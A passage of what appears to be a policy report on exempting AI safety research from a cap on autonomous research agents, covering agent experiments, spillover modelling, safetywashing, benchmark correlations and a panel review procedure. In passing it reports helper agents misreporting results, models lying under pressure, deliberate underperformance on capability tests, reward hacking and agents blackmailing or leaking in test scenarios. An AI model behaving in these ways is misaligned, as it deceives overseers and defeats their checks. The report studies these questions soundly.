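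The August experiment did better on this point, since its methods worked on larger models and a related approach came close to Anthropic's own results on an early Opus 4.8. Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that agents can already speed up safety work on problems with a trustworthy score, if somebody checks for cheating and tests the results in other settings. But Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are much fuzzier.

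### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on less clearly defined research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked agents to write a conference paper on each. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed and graded the agents' papers. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resembles its training data.

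The agents ran on Opus 4.8, the model that found the repairs in August. They had six days, including a 24-hour extension, along with $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and web access. They did all the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for a clearer rewrite. The authors scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

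The agents' opening ideas were good and resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data, got weak results and gave up on them. The agent working on personas had planned to spend at least 36 hours exploring three methods but settled on one after five hours. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts for many of the reasons the human reviewers later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Neither agent started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

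Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. But the agents reported negative results honestly, and the main agent caught five cases where a helper agent had invented or misreported a result.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the question in their own way. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, and the August study came partly from a company that sells the agents it tested. Kirgis and colleagues have published most of the material for others to judge, and they plan to test newer models. Even so, the same model did well in one setting and badly in the other within a few weeks. That suggests the gain from an exemption depends heavily on how much of safety research can be scored, which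 nobody seems to have measured.

### Why exempt safety research, and why not

Supporters of an exemption argue that alignment has too few researchers. Wen and colleagues write that the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them, so time spent on well-defined problems is taken from vaguer ones that need human judgement. Agents that took over the well-defined problems would free people for the rest. Without an exemption, safety projects have to compete for the agents' limited allowance with projects that make money, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that fierce competition already draws both human and AI labour away from safety.

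Safety research may also be worth more under a cap than without one. Much of it consists of finding out when a system is becoming too dangerous, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that this knowledge has little value to a developer that can't stop. They are arguing against a race between nations, but a cap gives a regulator one of the means of restraint they say safety research needs, so the research's warnings are more likely to lead to action.

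The Kirgis result supports the objection that agents won't speed up safety research much. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour and make safety look better than it is. Chen and colleagues have a related worry. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test, but a fault that appears only after an agent has worked for several days needs many long runs to study, and a fault nobody has seen before has no benchmark. Alignment might therefore keep improving, but more slowly than capabilities. Agents may also misjudge safety in ways their supervisors don't notice.

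Anthropic hopes that better ways for weak models to teach strong ones could eventually train agents to judge fuzzier research, which would widen the range of work they can speed up. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies track whether automation is speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research. They consider research skill tests and staff surveys the easiest ways to start. A regulator could ask for these figures before making an exemption more generous.

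Another objection is that a cap helps safety researchers even without an exemption. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI progresses twice as fast, each generation of models is current for half as long, so researchers get half as much time to study and use it before something more dangerous replaces it. On this view, a cap already gives safety research the time it lacks by slowing development, and an exemption would use up some of that time.

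Some people doubt that the extra time is worth much, because alignment research may need more capable models, both to study and to work as researchers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree but reply that many of the dangers need laws, international agreements and institutional changes, which faster AI does little to speed up. Their argument assumes that safety researchers keep working at the same pace while capabilities slow down, but an autonomy cap that covers all AI research slows safety researchers too.

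The last objection is that safety research can also advance capabilities, as it sometimes has in the past. For example, methods for training a strong model on a weak teacher's labels are meant to keep future systems under control, but they would also help a company train better coding models on mediocre data. If this happens often, capabilities will improve faster as agents do more safety work.

### A laboratory with assumed numbers

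A small model shows how these arguments fit together. All its figures are assumptions. Without agents, a laboratory would do 800 units of capabilities work and 200 units of safety work in a year. If agents do a share *a* of the work and are *k* times as fast as people, output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*).

Suppose a project would take people 100 days, and agents work ten times as fast. If a cap allows the agents to do 30% of the work, people need 70 days for their part and the agents need 3. The project takes 73 days, so the laboratory gets 1.37 times as much done. If the agents may do 80%, people need 20 days and the agents 8, so the laboratory gets 3.57 times as much done. Under the 30% cap, the laboratory could not get more than 1.43 times as much done, even with infinitely fast agents.

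Now suppose that 30% of safety output spills over, so that 100 units of it advance capabilities as much as 30 units of capabilities output do. Under a 30% cap on all research, the laboratory produces 274 units of safety output and 1,178 units of capabilities output, of which 1,096 come from capabilities research and 82 from spillover. If the cap exempts safety research and agents do 80% of it, safety output rises to 714 and spillover to 214. Capabilities output then rises by 11%, to 1,310.

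Suppose also that a dangerous capability arrives once the laboratory has produced a fixed amount of capabilities output, and that this takes a year with no cap and agents doing 80% of all the work.

| Rule | Safety output per year | Capabilities output per year | Months until the dangerous capability | Safety output by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, agents do 80% of all work | 714 | 3,071 | 12 | 714 |
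| 30% cap on all work | 274 | 1,178 | 31 | 714 |
| 30% cap, agents do 80% of safety work | 714 | 1,310 | 28 | 1,674 |

The cap without an exemption delays the danger by 19 months, but the laboratory does no more safety research before the danger arrives than it would with no cap, because the slower pace cancels out the extra time. With the exemption, the delay shrinks to 16 months, but the laboratory does more than twice as much safety research before the danger arrives.

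The direction of these effects doesn't depend on the numbers. If *S* is safety output, *C* is the output of capabilities research and *s* is the spillover rate, the ratio of safety to capabilities is

*S* / (*C* + *sS*) = 1 / (*C*/*S* + *s*).

An exemption raises *S* and leaves *C* alone, so *C*/*S* falls and the ratio rises, however large the spillover. But if there is any spillover, *C* + *sS* also rises, so dangerous capabilities arrive sooner than they would under the same cap without an exemption. In this model, someone who cares most about how much safety research is finished by the time dangerous capabilities arrive should want the exemption, while someone who cares most about delaying those capabilities should oppose it.

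Both can be reasonable, depending on what the time is for. More research produces a better method for detecting deception sooner. Stockpiling vaccines, passing a law or reaching an agreement between the United States and China mostly takes months and years, and no amount of alignment research replaces them. Losing three months out of 31 could matter a lot if the law would have passed in month 30.

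### How the answer changes with the assumptions

The spillover rate is the least certain number. AI Futures Project's spillover assumption for its reserved share amounts to a rate of 20%, at which the exemption would raise capabilities output by about 8%. At a rate of 60%, the increase would be 21%.

The exemption also means that moving resources from capabilities to safety, as a company might under IFP's plan, slows capabilities less. A unit of capabilities work under the 30% cap yields 1.37 units of output. A unit of exempt safety work yields 3.57 units of safety output, and 30% of that, or 1.07 units, spills over into capabilities. So moving 100 units of work from capabilities to safety removes 137 units of capabilities output and adds back 107. At a spillover rate of about 38%, the move would not slow capabilities. If a company has relabelled capabilities work as safety research, all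 3.57 units go into capabilities.

If safety research is harder to speed up than capabilities research, the exemption adds less to the output of both. Suppose agents are only twice as fast as people at safety work but still ten times as fast at capabilities work. The exemption then raises safety output from 235 to 333 units, instead of from 274 to 714, and raises capabilities output by only 2.5%. The ratio of safety to capabilities output rises from 0.20 to 0.28, instead of from 0.23 to 0.55. Sceptics who think agents are bad at safety research therefore have less reason to support an exemption, but also less reason to fear one, unless spillover comes mainly from the projects agents are good at. That is possible, because problems that can be scored automatically are convenient for both kinds of research.

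The model leaves out the feedback loop. If better AI models make the agents faster, an 11% increase in capabilities output this year could lead to a larger one next year, and the danger would arrive earlier than the table suggests. The model also counts all safety output as equally good. If people can no longer check what agents produce, 714 units might be worth less than 274 units that somebody has understood. Finally, the model doesn't limit computing power. Real safety experiments would use chips that could otherwise train new AI models, which would offset part of the spillover.

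Finally, an exemption gains nothing unless the cap is restricting research. Claude led about 26% of research and development at Anthropic in August, so a 30% cap might not have restricted anything then. The case for an exemption gets stronger as agents become able to do a larger share of safety work than the cap allows.

### One forecaster's odds

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction, describes the United States and China delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One of its authors has put his or her personal odds of a "great future" at 95% with a well-executed ten-year slowdown like the one in the scenario, 50% with an equally long slowdown that relies on harsh limits on computing power and makes no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown.

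These estimates are one person's judgements, not calculations. The 45-point gap between the two slowdowns doesn't measure the value of an exemption, because the managed version differs in other ways. For example, it includes much more openness about research and lets developers accept less efficient designs that are easier to monitor. The 95% also seems to be conditional on the plan staying on course. One of the author's colleagues thinks an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years.

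The reasoning is more useful than the numbers. The author thinks how much relevant safety research gets done during a slowdown matters more than how long the slowdown lasts. Solving alignment well enough to avoid the worst outcomes might take hundreds or thousands of years of work at human speed, which only large numbers of capable agents could fit into a decade. If so, a five-year slowdown that used agents well could reduce the risk of an AI takeover more than a ten-year one that stopped at a low level of capability. Someone who thinks alignment needs less work, or that agents can't be trusted with it, would estimate different odds.

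The same author still thinks the cruder slowdown is probably better than nothing. It doesn't exempt safety research because the author assumes that, in that scenario, nobody can tell safety research from capabilities research.

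## Testing whether safety and capabilities research can be told apart

Most forms of exemption require someone to identify which of a developer's projects are safety research. A regulator could judge by the developer's stated purpose, the topic or method, the measured effect on models, or who can use the results. Each test misclassifies some projects, but they fail on different kinds of work.

### The developer's stated purpose

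The simplest test is to ask what a project is for. Before agents start work, the developer files a short statement explaining what harm the project should reduce and how. A reviewer can compare it with the agents' instructions and the score they have to improve. The test correctly exempts a monitor that stops agents from copying a model off the company's servers, since nobody would build one to make the model more capable.

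But a statement is easy to write, and it can mislead without containing a lie. A company that wants agents to finish longer programming jobs can call the project reliability research, and reliability is a real safety goal. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title word for presenting capabilities improvements as progress on safety. It describes companies doing this for public relations and researchers doing it to win grants. It also describes "safety by association", in which people assume that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is safety work, even if it would look like an ordinary capabilities paper with different authors. An exemption would add a stronger incentive to present capabilities work as safety research than public relations or grants do.

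Classifying research by its purpose can mislead even when the purpose is sincere. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and training rewards the first model for outputs that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals too complicated to write as a formula. Using about 900 human comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

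In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3 and presented the result, InstructGPT, as alignment research. Its evaluators preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Later that year, OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way. A purpose test would have exempted the robot experiments and InstructGPT, and those exemptions would have matched the researchers' aims.

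How much RLHF sped up AI is harder to establish. Christiano's 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* defended the work, arguing that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solutions. He thought RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it anyway as it became more valuable. He also expected safety research to account for a small part of total capabilities gains, since few people do it and they aren't trying to speed up AI. Avoiding RLHF, he argued, might only have hidden what models could already do, making later progress more abrupt.

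Critics such as Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF had helped make ChatGPT possible, and that ChatGPT's success had drawn far more money and competition into AI. On this view, Christiano counted the technical gain but left out the larger commercial effect.

The evidence supports part of each position. InstructGPT was trained first on good answers written by people and then on the comparisons, so the famous result for the small model reflects both steps. At full size, training on the written answers alone produced responses that evaluators preferred to GPT-3's, which fits Christiano's point about imitation. But preference training improved on that, and OpenAI chose to use it. ChatGPT also had a better underlying model than the original GPT-3 and a free public website, and nobody can say how popular it would have been without RLHF. It is well established that alignment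 research produced a method that companies used to build better products. The claim that it brought dangerous AI much closer depends on a guess about how soon someone else would have developed the method.

Christiano himself warned against assuming that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. A purpose test that keeps exempting a line of work because of why people started it makes the same mistake. Ten years after the robot experiments, a company could still truthfully say that a project to make its chatbot more popular aligns the chatbot with human preferences.

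### Topic and method

A regulator could instead publish a list of exempt topics. After the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced something close to such a list, dividing safety research into four areas. Risk assessment includes testing models for dangerous abilities and estimating their effects on society. Development includes filtering training data, designing systems that resist attack and verifying that they work as specified. Control means monitoring systems and intervening when something goes wrong. Societal resilience, which became a separate area in 2026, means preparing society for failures and misuse, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

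The contributors wrote the list to guide research funding, standards and international cooperation, so they didn't need to exclude capabilities work. Used as an exemption, the list would cover a good deal of that work. For example, it includes research on making agents reliable and secure. The contributors note that doubts about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to adopting agents, so progress there helps innovation as much as safety.

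IFP instead defines the category as research that makes further automation safer, either by making models safer or by making society more resilient. Resilience research rarely makes models more capable. But a model that is safer to use for automated research is also more useful for it, so work on safer models overlaps with what a capabilities team wants.

A topic list correctly exempts DNA screening, whatever the developer's motives. It is less reliable for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they don't fully understand. Many oversight experiments measure whether a method helps someone answer difficult questions correctly, and a method that does so may simply be a better way to train models. For example, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was meant to make realistic oversight experiments possible, but researchers now commonly use it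 to measure how capable a model is.

The words on a list can also be ambiguous. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) points out that the *International AI Safety Report* defines safety broadly enough to include preventing malicious use, while the term originally referred mainly to aligning and controlling future general AI. Under the broader definition, an agent that finds weaknesses in software so that its owner can fix them might qualify, even though the same skill is useful for attacks. A developer can exploit this ambiguity more easily than it could fake an experiment, because it only has to choose the projects within the listed topics that will help its products most.

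Research methods might help distinguish safety research from capabilities research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that mainstream AI research and alignment research need different evidence. Mainstream researchers show that a system can do something and report its average performance, while alignment researchers have to show that a system won't do something, even in the worst case and when someone is trying to make it. A result of 99.9% would be excellent in most of AI, but a safety researcher has to worry about the other 0.1%. A regulator could therefore exempt projects that look for failures and try to rule them out, which would correctly include agents that spend a week trying to trick a model into revealing private information.

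Requiring adversarial tests and independent checks would also exclude much existing safety research. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that only four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but it suggests that the rule would have to be much looser than the ideal to avoid rejecting papers that are clearly alignment research. Tests of dangerous abilities would be hard to classify too, because showing that a model can plan a cyberattack demonstrates a capability. But this version of the rule is harder to satisfy dishonestly, because a developer would have to pay for the adversarial tests, which would be useful even if the project's real goal was something else.

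### Interpretability and the problem of delay

Interpretability research passes both the purpose test and the topic test, usually rightly. Studying a model this way doesn't change it, but understanding how it works can help people build a better one. Nate Soares of MIRI raised this worry in a 2023 post titled *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. The post reaffirms his support for interpretability research but argues that researchers who come to understand AI well enough to advance the frontier significantly should keep those findings private.

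Interpretability has influenced model design in some modest cases. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Later that year, Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford investigated why state space models, which need less computation than standard transformers, performed worse as language models. They tested state space models on small tasks, including one based on induction heads, and found that the models struggled to recall earlier words and compare words. They then designed a component, H3, that could do both. Simple recall tasks also guided the design of Hyena, a related architecture from 2023.

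This shows that interpretability gave designers a useful diagnostic test. They might have succeeded without it, since Fu and colleagues' other task came from older research on memory in neural networks and exposed a similar weakness. The evidence also doesn't show that interpretability made the leading commercial models much better. Soares's argument was about what would happen if the field succeeded, so the small effect so far isn't strong evidence against him. But a regulator who capped all interpretability research today would give up a lot of safety work to avoid a spillover that has been small, as far as anyone can document.

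For an exemption, how long safety research takes to affect capabilities matters more than how large the effect is. When Anthropic researchers published their study of induction heads, a regulator couldn't have told from its purpose or topic, or by measuring its effect on a model, that it would help design a more efficient language model.

### Measured effects on models

A regulator who doesn't trust a project's "safety" label could test a model's safety and capability before and after the project, and exempt the project if safety improved and capability stayed about the same. The repairs that Anthropic's agents found in August would probably pass, because Chen and colleagues tested them for both safety and general capability.

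The study of induction heads would not have changed any scores. It would have passed a rule that only prohibited capability gains, but failed one that required safety improvements. In Anthropic's work on training a strong model with a weak teacher, the better the safety method works, the more it looks like a capabilities gain.

The test also needs safety scores that don't simply measure capability. Ren and colleagues investigated this problem in 2024, when many benchmarks were presented as measures of safety but few researchers had checked what they measured.

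They began with 12 ordinary capability benchmarks in areas such as maths, medical knowledge and common-sense reasoning, and collected scores for 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled the columns so that each had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that looks for the single direction along which the models differ most. A model's position along that direction is its capabilities score:

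capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ,

where *B* is the rescaled table and *PC*₁ is the direction, expressed as a list of weights for the benchmarks. Among chat models, this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in all 12 benchmarks. A large Mixtral model scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the chat models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Higher safety scores always meant safer models. A correlation of 1 means the more capable model is always the safer one, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the more capable model is always less safe. For comparison, two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. They considered anything below 0.40 low.

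| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in oversight research) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Expert science questions (used in oversight research) | GPQA | 0.78 |
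| Winning votes from users | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

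About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. A developer could have improved its scores on TruthfulQA or ETHICS by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research. Bigger models did not automatically score better on the other benchmarks, and on some they did worse. Models that knew more about ethics did not behave more ethically in the text games.

Whether an improvement looks like safety or capabilities progress can depend as much on how researchers score a property as on the property itself. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, whereas a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score also contains a term that shrinks as a model gets more accurate. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says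 it is 60% sure, and another is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the extra term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second, so the second seems better calibrated when it is only more accurate. A developer who could choose the measure could therefore report a capabilities gain as a safety gain.

Ren and colleagues argue that researchers should concentrate on safety properties that don't improve with scale. They are particularly critical of work on alignment with human preferences and scalable oversight, which they think largely overlaps with capabilities research. Their results on preferences are relevant to the RLHF debate, because some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench. A sufficiently capable model can therefore give answers people like without preference training. But the comparison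 is between different models, so it doesn't show how much RLHF improves any one of them.

The results are also a limited basis for an exemption. A high correlation across models means that a property tends to improve along with capabilities, not that a project aimed at the property improves them. For example, someone could teach a small model to avoid common misconceptions without making it better at anything else. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that work on a property benefits only safety. Sycophancy gets worse as models become more capable, yet a less sycophantic model may be a better product. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability and a few other fields that had no established benchmarks. Supporters of scalable oversight can reply that it is meant for AI systems smarter than their supervisors, which none of the tested models were.

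### What later studies found

Several studies have extended the analysis, but no published study seems to have repeated all of it on newer models. Most of the extensions measure how models behave under pressure or temptation rather than what they know, and generally find that more capable models are not reliably safer.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, measures honesty separately from accuracy. It found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest, and that models which did well on truthfulness benchmarks would often lie when pressured. Simple methods, such as changing a model's internal representations, made it more honest. This is the most encouraging of the results for an exemption, because the topic mostly tracked capabilities in 2024, and this paper found a part of it that safety researchers can improve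 separately from capabilities.

*PropensityBench* (2025) tests how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which covers human-rights scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Newer Gemini models gained about 0.6 in capability and no more than 0.11 in avoiding harm. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, concludes that training aimed specifically at safe behaviour made agents less vulnerable than gains in general capability would predict.

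Some models get good safety scores only because they aren't able to do anything harmful. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested this with eight models that operate a phone. General skill with the phone correlated at 0.91 with producing a relevant action at a risky moment, but only at 0.24 with choosing the safe action once the model had produced one. Two models both scored about 53% on ordinary phone tasks, but one chose safely 88% of the time and the other 31%. A regulator who counted every harmless failure as safety would have given models credit for lacking skill.

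Li, Fung and colleagues reviewed 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) and found two patterns that fit the 2024 results. In several benchmarks, agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. In others, more capable models were easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own, though Li and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

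*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to the 2024 study, is more cautious. It compared the results of up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks with a capability score based on GPQA and a general knowledge test. The capability score had a correlation of 0.60 with success on ordinary tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, meaning more capable models tended to behave worse, but this weakened to −0.16 when the panel was expanded to 40 models. With the same expansion, its correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34. The uncertainty is large enough that neither change may be real. The safest reading is that capability is a poor guide to these kinds of safety, not that it makes them worse.

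They also found that models of similar capability had different safety scores depending on which company made them. This is also a correlation, but it is consistent with companies' training choices affecting safety separately from capability, which an exemption depends on.

Wang and colleagues' early results show how small samples can mislead. In their first seven models, being good at recognising harmless behaviour seemed to go with a greater willingness to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 would have shown a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The phone study used eight models, so the same doubt applies to it. A regulator who judged a developer's projects using a handful of that developer's models would have even weaker evidence.

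*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those measuring the same kind of capability ranked models in similar orders, while those measuring the same kind of safety often did not. For refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content, many of the correlations between benchmarks were near zero or negative. This may only mean that safety has many parts, but it means a rule can't rely on a single safety score and has to specify which property a project should improve and which test to use.

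Researchers also disagree about what safety scores are for. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, argue that these scores measure the potential to cause harm, so GPT-5 can count as less safe than GPT-2 because it could help design a weapon. On that view, a project that made GPT-5 more honest and slightly more capable might leave it safer in one sense and less safe in another, and no statistical method settles which matters more.

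### Gaming a measurement

Cheating on a measurement is harder than cheating in a written statement, but it can be done more subtly. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. Wang and colleagues calculated that a model that called every record unsafe would find all the unsafe ones, and 52.7% of its warnings would be correct. It would get 0.69 on the benchmark's main score, which combines those two figures. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A developer could therefore claim a large gain by training its model to call every record unsafe.

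A developer could also hide a gain in capability. AI Futures Project worries that companies might make their models underperform on capability tests to avoid tighter limits. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and checking the company's research for signs of it. Under an exemption, developers would have this incentive for every project near the border between safety and capabilities research.

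Small gains might escape the test even if everyone is honest. Suppose a capability test can't reliably detect a change of less than one point, and 20 exempt projects each add half a point. Every project would pass, but if the gains add up, the next model would be ten points better. A regulator could test the combined result every few months, which would detect the total gain but not show which projects caused it.

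### Who can use the result

The remaining test is who would benefit from a project. An assessor could ask whether the developer's capabilities teams would want the result, or whether it is mainly useful to outsiders such as regulators, hospitals and rival companies. A public test of whether models lie under pressure, for example, is mainly useful to outsiders. Anyone could use it to check a model, and a developer that trained its models to do well on it would mainly get more honest models.

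The simplest version of this test is a publication requirement, which AI Futures Project chose for its reserved share. This discourages capabilities research but doesn't identify it. RLHF, for example, would have passed because Christiano and colleagues published the method in 2017, and every company that later built a chatbot could use it. If the aim is to slow the whole industry, a published result that helps four companies may be worse than a secret one that helps only one.

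The test also produces errors in the other direction. A monitor designed around the secret architecture of a company's best model might prevent a disaster, but nobody outside the company could use it.

A developer could cheat by publishing something that looks useful but lacks the details that make it work. It could release code without the data, or describe a method so vaguely that competitors waste months on it. But competitors who fail to reproduce a result have good reason to complain, and AI Futures Project would give auditors the full records of the work. Publication is therefore probably the hardest of the four tests to cheat on, but it also gives a regulator the least evidence about whether a project is safety research.

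### Where the line holds

Models of AI policy often assume that safety research can be told apart from capabilities research. For example, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that a company puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and that computing power spent on safety doesn't advance the frontier at all. That last assumption is reasonable for some kinds of safety research and clearly wrong for others. The paper also quotes Anthropic describing its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between uses.

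Work on society's defences is the easiest to tell apart from capabilities research. Screening DNA orders, reporting incidents and planning for attacks don't make a model better at research. The main exception is software security, where a tool that finds weaknesses can help attackers. Removing dangerous knowledge from models is also fairly easy to recognise. Knowledge useful for weapons normally grows with general capability, so a project that reduces that knowledge without changing general capability stands out in test scores.

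Tests of how models behave are almost as clear, since they don't change the model. They can still advance capabilities if a developer later trains a model on a difficult test, and a test of whether models can do research is more useful for that than a test of whether they lie. Monitors that watch agents are similarly clear. A good monitor might encourage a company to run many more agents, but the cap would still limit how much capabilities research those agents could do.

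Training models to be honest under pressure, resist jailbreaks or stop flattering users is a reasonable middle case. Later studies suggest that these behaviours don't come automatically with capability, so they need separate work. Testing a model before and after a project would usually show whether the project had also raised its capabilities, but it wouldn't measure the commercial value of a model that customers trust more.

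Research on preference training, factual accuracy, reliability in long tasks and much of scalable oversight often makes a model both safer and more capable. A developer could honestly describe such a project as either safety or capabilities research, and it would be hard to determine which description was right using any of the four tests. Interpretability looks like purely safety research when it is done, but other people could later use the findings to make models more capable.

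AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities work, while the Institute for Progress and the contributors in Singapore assume that safety research is distinct enough to fund and encourage by name. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a funder loses little if a tenth of its money goes to projects that also improve products, but a regulator with the same error rate could be giving unlimited agents to capabilities research. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a frontier company's safety research is distinct from capabilities work and how much is mixed with it. A short list of exempt topics would cover most of that research if it is mainly monitoring, testing and removing dangerous knowledge, but would leave out the largest part of alignment research if it is mainly training models to do what people want.

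## Classifying dual-use safety projects

A published list of exempt topics can settle the easy cases, but someone has to examine each project in dual-use safety research, where the results also make AI systems more capable. No AI regulator seems to do this yet. The United States has sorted dual-use biological research since 2012, and its rules suggest what a procedure needs and how it can go wrong.

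### A procedure

A workable procedure for AI could have seven steps.

1. Before agents start work, the developer files a declaration signed by a named employee. It covers the harm the project should reduce, how the team will measure success, any effect on capabilities the team expects, what the agents will produce (such as code, data or a changed model) and who will receive it.
2. A reviewer at the company who doesn't work on the project compares the declaration with the list of exempt topics. If the topic is on the list and the team expects no effect on capabilities, the reviewer exempts the project and sends the declaration to the regulator.
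3. All other projects go to an outside panel, which could include an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor working inside the company). The panel considers the project's purpose, topic, measured effects and likely users, and has ten working days to decide.
4. The panel chooses one of three outcomes. If a project is exempt, agents may do as much of it as the developer likes. If it is exempt with conditions, the developer must also limit how it uses the results. If it is capped, it counts towards the autonomy cap like any other research.
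5. If the panel is in doubt or runs out of time, the project is capped until the panel decides.
6. The developer can appeal to people who did not make the original decision. So can an embedded evaluator or an employee who thinks the panel exempted too much.
7. If the results raise capabilities more than the declaration predicted, or another team starts using them to train models, the agents stop. The developer tells the panel within 24 hours, and the panel decides again.

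A capped project can still go ahead if people direct it or the developer uses part of its agents' allowance on it. Wrongly capping a safety project therefore slows it down, while wrongly exempting a capabilities project lets an unlimited number of agents work on it.

Whether doubtful projects should be capped depends on the size of those two errors. Let *p* be the chance that a project is really capabilities work, *B* the benefit of letting agents loose on it if it is real safety work, and *H* the harm if it isn't. The panel should exempt the project when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, which means when

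*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm is three times the benefit, the panel should exempt only projects with less than a 25% chance of being capabilities work. The middle outcome is useful because conditions on the results can reduce the harm, and if they reduce it until it equals the benefit, the threshold rises to 50%. Someone who thinks alignment is badly short of researchers might put the harm at half the benefit, which would raise the threshold to 67% and make it more sensible to exempt doubtful projects. But exempting doubtful projects by default would reward vague declarations, because a developer could get an exemption by leaving the panel unsure.

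Reclassifying a project can stop agents from doing more of the work and restrict what the developer does with the findings, but it can't undo what the developer has already learned. A regulator could also count the work already done against the developer's allowance, but then teams would have a reason to hide unexpected results. A reasonable compromise is to count past work only when the team should have predicted the effect and left it out of the declaration.

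### Eight projects

Here is how a panel might decide eight projects, assuming that general capability tests show no unexpected gains.

| Project | Outcome | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Test for deceptive behaviour | Exempt | Training a model on the test |
| Refusal training | Exempt | Aiming mainly to reduce refusals of harmless requests |
| Classifier that monitors agents | Exempt | Using its data to train better agents |
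| Removal of hazardous knowledge | Exempt | A gain in general capability |
| Fix for reward hacking | Exempt with conditions | Repairing the tasks used to train the next flagship model |
| Interpretability tool that reveals wasted computation | Exempt with conditions | Using the findings to make models cheaper |
| Training for honesty and calibration | Exempt with conditions | Greater accuracy than the team declared |
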